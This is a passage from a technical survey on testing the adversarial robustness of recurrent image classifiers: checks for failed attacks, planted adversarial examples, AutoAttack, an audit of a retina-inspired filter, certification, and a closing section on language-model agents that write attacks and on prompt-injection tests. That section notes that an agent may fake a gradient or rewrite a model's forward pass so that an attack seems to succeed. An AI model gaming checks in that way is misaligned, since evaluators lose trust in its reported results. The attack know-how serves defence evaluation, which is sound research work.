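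*DiffAttack* (2023) found that a purifier was most robust at a moderate loop length, and attributes the weakness of short loops partly to their gradients being easier to compute. If that is right, some of the longer loop's advantage arose because the attack failed. The clearest sign that an attack has failed is accuracy that rises with the number of iterations under end-to-end PGD but not under transferred images, as RAFT's did between six and twelve iterations.

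### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into automatic tests that run alongside an attack.

| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average across 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient |
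| Silent success | The last point fails, but an earlier point on the path succeeded | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | An input fools the substitute model but not the target | A closer substitute or a better loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack with no limit fails | A different loss |

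The tester runs the first two checks on about ten inputs before spending time on the full attack, and the next three afterwards. If none of these checks finds a problem and the full attack still fails, the tester then runs the unlimited attack.

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success bug in the PGD code of all four of the most popular attack libraries. It also affected the original test of a defence that keeps only each layer's largest activations, which had reported 67% robust accuracy. Averaging the gradient, keeping the best point and adding steps cut this to 9%, but two indicators of attack failure still fired, so the true figure may be lower.

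Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when none of the six indicators triggers. Recurrent models need particular care because the first indicator triggers only when the whole gradient is zero, so it does not trigger if truncation leaves only the last iteration's term.

Five of the six indicators miss a failed attack on the loop $h_{t+1} = \tanh(3h_t - x)$. With a perturbation limit of 0.15, PGD moves the input from 0.1 to 0.25 and stops, although −0.05 would have flipped the output. These five do not fire because the gradient is not zero, the loss is smooth nearby, the last point is the best on the path, the loss has stopped improving, and the attack uses no substitute model. The sixth fires because, if inputs can range from −1 to 1, an unlimited attack ends at 1 with an output of about 0.95, which is still not flipped.

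That indicator may also raise false alarms. It fired on at least two of ten inputs for each of six published robust models, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. That judgment seems too strong, since an attack can go wrong far from an image and still work well within 8/255. A better response is to try other losses at the original limit and see whether accuracy falls.

### Planting adversarial examples

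All the checks so far look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead give the attack a problem with a known solution:

1. Around a clean image, draw some points well inside the permitted region and at least one on its edge.
2. Run them through the original network and record the features that enter its last layer.
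3. Replace that layer with a new two-class one, trained to separate the inner points from the edge points. Rescale its outputs to the original range, and skip the image if the separation is not perfect.
4. Attack the new classifier from the clean image, using exactly the attack from the evaluation.

Each edge point is an adversarial example for the new classifier, so a good attack should always find one. Zimmermann and colleagues require a success rate of at least 95%. They also run a random search with about as many queries, because an attack's success is weak evidence if random search succeeds too. They advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack passes if it then does much better than random search.

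Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed a test of whether their attack could find a planted adversarial example. One attack found it only 4% of the time. Its code had let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. Freezing those statistics and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 let the attack find the planted example every time, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%.

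Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack was sound, but the evaluation used it to push inputs away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, which sometimes corrected a mistake. In the other, random search already succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four improved attacks also failed the test even though they broke the defences they targeted. A failure therefore shows that a stronger attack may exist, but not how much accuracy it would remove.

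For a recurrent model, the recorded features should be the state from which the model computes its answer, either the final state or an average. The loop, gates, solver and stopping rule stay exactly as deployed. If the initial state is random, the tester runs each point many times and trains the new layer on all the resulting states. If the attack targets an early output, the tester adds a two-class layer there too, but the final two-class layer must still misclassify the planted example. In a network that reads a sequence, the tester can check directly whether the gradient reaches the early steps by planting changes only in those steps and restricting the attack to them.

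When a loop settles, the inner and edge points may end in almost the same state. The tester has to skip images where this happens, which may be the ones with the worst masking, and should report how many were skipped. The result also depends on which edge points are chosen. In the loop $h_{t+1} = \tanh(3h_t - x)$ with an input of 0.1, PGD would find an example planted at 0.25 but miss one at −0.05, where the state settles at the other resting point. At least some planted points should therefore lead to a different resting state, and a wide random search can find them.

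A newer method creates its test examples during training. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) give selected training images a wrong label, train the model, and then try to restore the right label with a small perturbation. On an adversarially trained network with 1% of the training images relabelled, this worked on 91.1% of the images for which the model had learned the wrong label. An ordinary attack on unaltered images succeeded on 36.8%. Jung and Szyller chose images close to the decision boundary, so a higher rate was expected, and nothing guarantees that a suitable perturbation exists. The method is better for finding a model's weak spots than for evaluating an attack.

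### From symptom to next attack

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM breaks images that PGD misses | PGD is stuck or has a poor step size | PGD with restarts and several step sizes, also started from FGSM's images |
| Square or transferred images beat PGD | The loop's gradient is unhelpful | First-pass and summed-loss PGD, then end-to-end PGD from the successful images |
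| An unlimited attack fails | Flat loss or misleading gradient | PGD with a logit loss, or a search that starts from an image of another class |
| Random search succeeds where PGD fails | Gradient close to zero, or hard gates | Square, and PGD from the points that random search found |
| Accuracy rises with the limit | Step size not scaled, or rounding error | PGD with rescaled steps in double precision |
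| The gradient is zero before a certain iteration, even in double precision | Detached state or truncation | End-to-end PGD with the path restored and checkpointing |
| The gradient is zero only in lower precision | Underflow or saturated probabilities | PGD in double precision with a logit loss |
| The gradient shrinks steadily towards early iterations | The state has settled | PGD on early outputs, and NES with wide probes |
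| Narrow finite differences disagree with the gradient | Coding error, hard gate or unconverged solver | PGD with corrected code, BPDA at the gate, or an unrolled solver |
| Narrow probes agree but wide ones do not | Another resting state lies within the limit | PGD on early outputs, NES with wide probes, or HopSkipJump |
| Results vary between runs | Random state or noise | PGD averaged over more draws, with repeated final checks |
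| Accuracy rises with iterations under PGD but not under transfer | The gradient worsens as the loop grows | Transfer from a shorter loop, then PGD from those images |
| The attack misses planted examples | The attack is too weak for this model | The same attack, retuned until it passes and then rerun on the real model |

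## Standards for reporting and judging a recurrent defence

No check can prove that an attack was strong enough, so anyone judging a robustness claim has to consider how hard the model's designers tried to break it. Researchers have slowly agreed on what that effort should include. Most of their advice comes from work on feedforward image classifiers, and some of it needs changing for recurrent and feedback networks.

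### How the standard developed

In his 2018 recommendations, Carlini argued that stopping existing attacks is a low bar for a defence. He used the example of rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places and can be broken by shifting back. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack, but the new cipher is no safer, because the attacker can shift by 14 as well. More than 200 defence papers were online at the time, and by his account well over half already met this bar. He also objected to comparing a new defence's accuracy under existing attacks with an old defence's accuracy under attacks built to break it. Papers on recurrent models can easily make a similar mistake, because end-to-end PGD is better suited to attacking the feedforward baseline than the recurrent model.

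Carlini now marks that page as out of date and refers readers to guidelines he and his colleagues published in 2019. The researchers ask for a precise threat model, clean accuracy, attacks adapted to the whole defence, every attack setting, and the code and weights. They prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long table of near-duplicates, and they advise against testing only with the attack used in training. Code matters because papers leave out details. In the study of the ICLR 2018 defences, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them. The researchers also warn against following the guidelines blindly, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not satisfy them all.

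Croce and Hein (2020) found that researchers could get an evaluation wrong even when they tried to follow the guidelines. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* introduced AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It runs Auto-PGD twice with different losses, then FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, and finally Square with 5,000 queries. The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. Auto-PGD starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and halves it at set checkpoints if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. After halving the step, it continues from the best point so far.

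The second Auto-PGD run uses a targeted version of a new loss, whose basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z$ are the logits and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third largest. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes no prediction and can push the cross-entropy gradient down to zero, but it leaves this ratio unchanged. Like Carlini and Wagner's logit loss, it copes with a saturated output but not with a gradient that vanishes inside the loop.

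Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack, and it has become the usual test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench as a ranking of more than 120 models that lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy, which may be lower if a stronger attack has been found.

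In the same year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Almost all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without fitting it to their own, or had chosen a loss that could reach its maximum without fooling the model. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They also found that adding a defence to adversarial training often made a model less robust than adversarial training alone, because the training examples came from a weak attack. The unconverged equilibrium model had the same problem. No single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

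### Where a fixed suite falls short

In the standard version of AutoAttack, three of the four attacks follow the gradient of the output the model returns. If the recurrent loop makes that gradient unreliable, all three can fail together. The only independent test left is then Square, which makes 5,000 queries and doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack was weaker than ten-step PGD in many of the tests on equilibrium models.

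RobustBench excludes models whose input gradient is zero, models with randomness, and models that run an optimisation at test time. These rules exclude many recurrent networks. Spiking networks have zero input gradient, Deep Feedback Models have randomness, and Predify runs an optimisation at test time.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defences that run an iterative procedure on every test input. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (2/255 in the second row). "Without the loop" means the underlying network alone, and computation is given relative to that network.

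| What the loop does | Cost | Reported | Re-evaluated | Without the loop | Attack that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs features through a differential equation | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | Transfer from the underlying network |
| Adds control signals to each layer | 59× | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Lowers the confidence in all classes | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | Transfer, plus BPDA with averaging |
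| Raises the confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | RayS, which uses only labels |
| Makes altered copies of the image agree | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | BPDA over the intermediate images |
| Takes one step towards a "clean" verdict from a discriminator | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | Auto-PGD with the exact gradient |
| Takes several such steps | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
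| Restores structure learned from image pairs | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | BPDA with averaging |
| Denoises with a learned score | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | Exact gradient with averaging |

Five of the nine defences used an underlying network that was already robust. Adding the loop made none of the five more robust and appeared to weaken four. Testing the nine defences took eight different combinations of techniques, so a tester who chose one combination in advance would have overestimated the robustness of most of the other defences.

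The first row is SODEF, which passes a network's features through a differential equation with stable resting points. Its designers ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and transferred the results to SODEF. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so against a robust network most of the transferred images were clean. Croce and colleagues repeated this test on 1,000 images and measured 60.9% accuracy. When they instead transferred the image with the highest loss, whether or not it had fooled the underlying network, accuracy fell to 52.2%. That is 1.7 points below the underlying network, a difference of 17 images, which is too few to show that the differential equation does harm, but the reported four-point gain disappeared. SODEF's true robust accuracy may be lower still, because that attack never used SODEF's own gradient. With a larger underlying network, adding AutoAttack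 on SODEF itself lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 64.2%.

The closed-loop control defence in the second row adds a correction to each layer's output, chosen by gradient descent to make the activations resemble those of normal images. Its designers called an adaptive attack infeasible, partly because the gradient of that optimisation is hard to compute. Croce and colleagues avoided computing it by running the optimisation, treating the resulting corrections as constants, and differentiating only the final forward pass. On their own copy of the model, accuracy was 34.5% on images made by a 20-step attack on the underlying network, 9.5% under the adaptive version of that attack, and 5.6% under Auto-PGD. They had to guess some undocumented settings, so the copy may differ from the original. The same method was suggested earlier for Rafid and Sandu's feedback controller, but nobody seems to have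 tried it there.

Attacking the intermediate states was also effective. For the defence in the fifth row, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the images the cleaning loop produced along the way, much like a summed-loss attack on a feedback network.

The defence in the fourth row had no real effect on robustness. It raises the classifier's confidence in its own answer, which cannot change that answer apart from rounding errors, but flattens the loss enough to hamper the PGD and Square attacks. Under RayS, which does not use confidence, the defended and undefended models were equally fragile.

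### A checklist for recurrent models

Few of the items below are new. They combine the general advice with the settings and gradient routes that a loop adds.

1. State the threat model, the number of iterations in training and at test time, the stopping rule, the solver and its tolerance, the initial state, the numerical precision, and which output counts as the answer. For a stream, say when the state resets.
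2. Give clean accuracy at every iteration count that a user can choose.
3. Attack through several gradient routes. At a minimum these are the final output, the first output that is better than chance, and either an intermediate output or a sum of losses. Hard gates and solvers need more than one stand-in. Say whether any code detaches the state or truncates the gradient.
4. Transfer images from the same network with the loop switched off or shortened, and keep the highest-loss image even when it fails on the source.
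5. Run one gradient-free attack that uses class scores and one that uses only labels.
6. If the model is random, give the number of draws per attack step and the rule for counting a success. Repeat the attack with the randomness fixed. If it still fails, the randomness was not what stopped it.
7. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, at every iteration count the threat model allows.
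8. Raise the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and show the curve.
9. Compare the model with its own loop-free version, with a feedforward network that has as many parameters, and with one that uses as much computation. Attack each of them just as carefully.
10. Train several copies and report each result.
11. Release the code, the weights, the attacked images, and one command that classifies an input with the complete defence.

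Taking the per-image minimum over attacks (item 7) can lower the reported robust accuracy without any new attack. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly and two attacks each break 40 of them, so robust accuracy is 60% under either attack alone. If the two sets of broken images have 25 in common, the attacks together break $40 + 40 - 25 = 55$ images, and robust accuracy is at most 45%. That bound would be 60% if the sets were identical and 20% if they did not overlap. Readers cannot tell these cases apart when a paper publishes only the average for each attack, as the CNN-F paper did. When designers may choose among several outputs, they take the per-image minimum for each output before picking the best one.

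Item 8 costs more for a loop than for an ordinary network. An attack with 100 steps and 5 restarts on a model that runs 10 iterations needs

$$100 \times 5 \times 10 = 5{,}000$$

forward and backward passes through the repeated block for each image. Without the loop it needs 500. Averaging over 20 random draws raises the first figure to 100,000. With the same computing time as its baseline, the recurrent model would get only 10 attack steps per restart, so budgets should match in attack steps or, better, each attack should run until it converges. Carlini suggests starting from at least ten random points, which would double the figure of 5,000.

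Item 9 requires two feedforward baselines because parameter count doesn't measure computation when a network shares weights. A block that runs ten times has the parameters of one block and the running time of ten. Yang and colleagues compared their equilibrium models with feedforward networks of the same size, at about 10 million and 48 million parameters, but didn't match them in computation. An adversarially trained feedforward network that used as much computation as an equilibrium model might do better than either of the networks compared.

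Several training runs are needed because robustness can vary greatly with the random seed, as it did in the TRADES experiments. The choice of test images also adds noise. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a two-point gain from a single training run is weak evidence of an improvement.

### Auditing a retina-inspired block

A paper from April 2026 is a good case for the checklist because its own discussion contains the decisive experiment. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, put a model of the retina's light-sensing cells in front of an image classifier. Gap junctions are electrical connections through which current flows between neighbouring cells. The model has one cell per pixel, with voltage $V_i$:

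$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i - E_L) + g\sum_j (V_j - V_i) + I_i$$

Here $I_i$ is the current that the pixel produces, $g_L$ and $E_L$ describe a leak, and $g$ is the strength of the junctions with the neighbours $j$. The filter runs for 300 milliseconds, records each cell's peak voltage and rescales these peaks into an image for the classifier. It is equivalent to a recurrent network with fixed weights and 600 iterations when written with time steps of half a millisecond.

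The main tests used greyscale CIFAR-10 images, FGSM with a limit of 0.015, and 30-step PGD with a limit of 0.03, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three classifiers behind the filter. In the last two columns, the classifiers were also trained on images with random black and white pixels.

| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, noise training | PGD, noise training |
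|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 75.7 | 83.1 |
| VGG19 | 70.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Inception V3 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 79.4 | 85.0 |

Accuracy was about 89% without any attack or defence, so the last column looks remarkable. It also shows two of the warning signs. For ResNet50 and Inception V3, PGD did less damage than FGSM, although PGD took more steps and could change each pixel twice as much.

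Yue and colleagues generated adversarial examples by attacking the classifier on clean, unfiltered images, and applied the filter only afterwards. The attack left the recurrent block out of both the forward and backward passes, so it was weaker than BPDA. The classifier had trained only on filtered images, so the attack also computed its gradients on a kind of image the classifier had never seen. These results measure robustness against an attacker who doesn't know that the filter exists. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker and call resisting one a bare minimum.

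In their discussion, Yue and colleagues report that when they passed the gradient back through the block to FGSM and PGD, both attacks succeeded and the benefit disappeared. They conclude that the junctions probably mask the true gradient. In the introduction, however, they attribute this result to letting gradients through during training. That would be a different experiment, because training can create a weakness by changing the classifier's weights, while an attack on a finished model can only find existing weaknesses.

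Yue and colleagues suggest that the visual system may benefit from having no feedback from the cortex to the retina. That may matter for how a brain learns, but an attacker with a copy of the model can still differentiate the filter, because its equations are in the paper.

The equations also suggest why the first attacks failed. Apart from taking the peak and rescaling the brightness, the filter is linear, and its main effect is to blur. With the published leak of 1.4 nanosiemens and the stronger of the two junction settings, 5 nanosiemens, a settled filter weakens a checkerboard of alternating pixels about 30 times as much as a uniform change:

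$$\frac{g_L + 8g}{g_L} = \frac{1.4 + 40}{1.4} \approx 30$$

Adversarial changes to an ordinary classifier's inputs often contain a lot of fine detail, which a smoothing filter removes. An attacker who differentiates through the filter will favour broader patterns that survive it.

The DeepFool results need the same caution. DeepFool searches step by step for the smallest change that alters the label, and with the filter it needed more than ten times as many steps as with the other defences. Yue and colleagues read this as a sign of robustness, but they again computed the steps on the classifier alone. A search that takes longer because it follows the wrong gradient does not show how close the adversarial examples are.

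Judged by the checklist, the paper describes the filter and its settings well. It names FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, but reports no restarts, gradient-free attacks, repeated training runs or code release. The text gives no accuracy for the attack that went through the block, which should have been the main result. Another useful experiment would replace the 600 iterations with a single blur of the same strength. If both did equally well under every attack, the recurrence would add nothing. Adversarial training with gradients passing through the filter would show whether the combination has any value.

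### What a proof can add

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, by proving that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the answer. The cleanest results for recurrent models concern monotone equilibrium models, whose design guarantees that a resting state exists. In a common form the state satisfies

$$z^* = \sigma(W z^* + U x + b), \qquad v^{\top}(I - W)\,v \ge m\|v\|^2 \text{ for every } v$$

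with $m > 0$ and a function $\sigma$, such as ReLU, that never decreases and never has a slope above one.

Suppose the input changes by $\Delta x$ and the state by $\Delta z$. Because of the limits on $\sigma$'s slope, each entry of $\Delta z$ has the same sign as the matching entry of $W\Delta z + U\Delta x$ and is no larger, unless it is zero. Multiplying the two vectors together gives

$$\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \Delta z^{\top} W \Delta z + \Delta z^{\top} U \Delta x$$

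Moving the term in $W$ to the left and applying the condition on $I - W$ gives $m\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \|\Delta z\|\,\|U\|\,\|\Delta x\|$, and therefore

$$\|\Delta z\| \le \frac{\|U\|}{m}\,\|\Delta x\|$$

If a final linear layer $V$ turns the state into class scores, and the right class leads by a margin $M$, no change with an L2 length below

$$r = \frac{M\,m}{\sqrt{2}\,\|U\|\,\|V\|}$$

can alter the label. With a margin of 1, $m = 0.5$ and both norms equal to 1, this radius is 0.35. On a CIFAR-10 image, that guarantees safety against an L-infinity change of only about 1.6/255.

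The proof applies to the true resting state, which the solver may not reach. The earlier example $f(z; x) = -1.5z + x$ meets the condition with $m = 2.5$, yet plain iteration from zero never converged. A certificate for such a model must also cover the solver's error.

For networks with a fixed number of iterations, one can instead carry a range of possible values through the loop. The resulting bound is sound but often very loose, because simple versions of the method treat the input as if it could vary separately at each iteration. For example, in the loop $h_t = -0.9h_{t-1} + x$, changing $x$ by $\epsilon$ moves the state by only $0.46\epsilon$ after twenty iterations, but the range method gives a bound of $8.8\epsilon$. Tighter methods account for the shared input, but the computation they need grows with the number of units and iterations.

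Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without analysing the recurrent computation. It adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the winning label has probability at least $p$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the returned label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $s = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, this radius is 0.58. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies rather than to the original network. Running 10,000 copies of one image through a ten-iteration model takes 100,000 passes through the recurrent block.

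Scale remains the main obstacle to certification. Yang and colleagues note that the restricted layers of monotone models and the poor scaling of certification methods had limited earlier work on equilibrium models. This is partly why they studied attacks on general equilibrium models. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation limits. A certificate also covers only the inputs checked, although the certified share of a random test sample is still a useful estimate for unseen images.

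### Agents that write the attacks

Language-model agents have begun to write adaptive attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues' claim that these attacks can't be automated is now partly out of date. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 51 published implementations of image defences and asked for adversarial examples. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its clean value. In the first version, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and succeeded against 11 of the 51.

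The agent failed on most of the other defences before it had a usable gradient. It wrote a working forward pass for 31 defences, made 22 of them differentiable, and got a useful FGSM step on 13. In one case, an agent wrapped the problematic operation in a custom gradient that just returned the sum of the pixels. When a gradient existed but did not help the attack, the agents never found a fix. Loops often produce such gradients, so recurrent models are probably among the harder targets. The attempts were cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

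In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defences and an ensemble of agents broke 37%. The ensemble broke 87% of a second set of defences, which had been rewritten as tidy exercises. Those models date from 2025 and coding agents have improved greatly since, so the figures are best read as lower bounds for current agents.

Agents can also invent general methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they repeatedly modified and tested attack algorithms under a fixed compute budget, and the resulting attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper argues that such automated search should be the minimum for evaluating a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) argues similarly that a fixed prompt injection test measures robustness only to a "frozen" attack. Five of the defences it examined had kept a fixed attack's success rate very low. An adaptive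 attack succeeded more often against four of them, but the fifth, Progent, still resisted it.

For a recurrent image model, an agent could work through the third item of the checklist, trying every output, several substitutes for each gate and several ways of differentiating the solver. If the attack succeeds, the final check should use the original code on a machine the agent cannot modify, because an agent that rewrites the forward pass may break only its own copy of the model. Whether the attack fails depends on which agent tried and for how long, so the report should name the agent's model, its budget and the number of attempts. It should also show that the same agent could break a copy of the network that has the same loop but no adversarial training.
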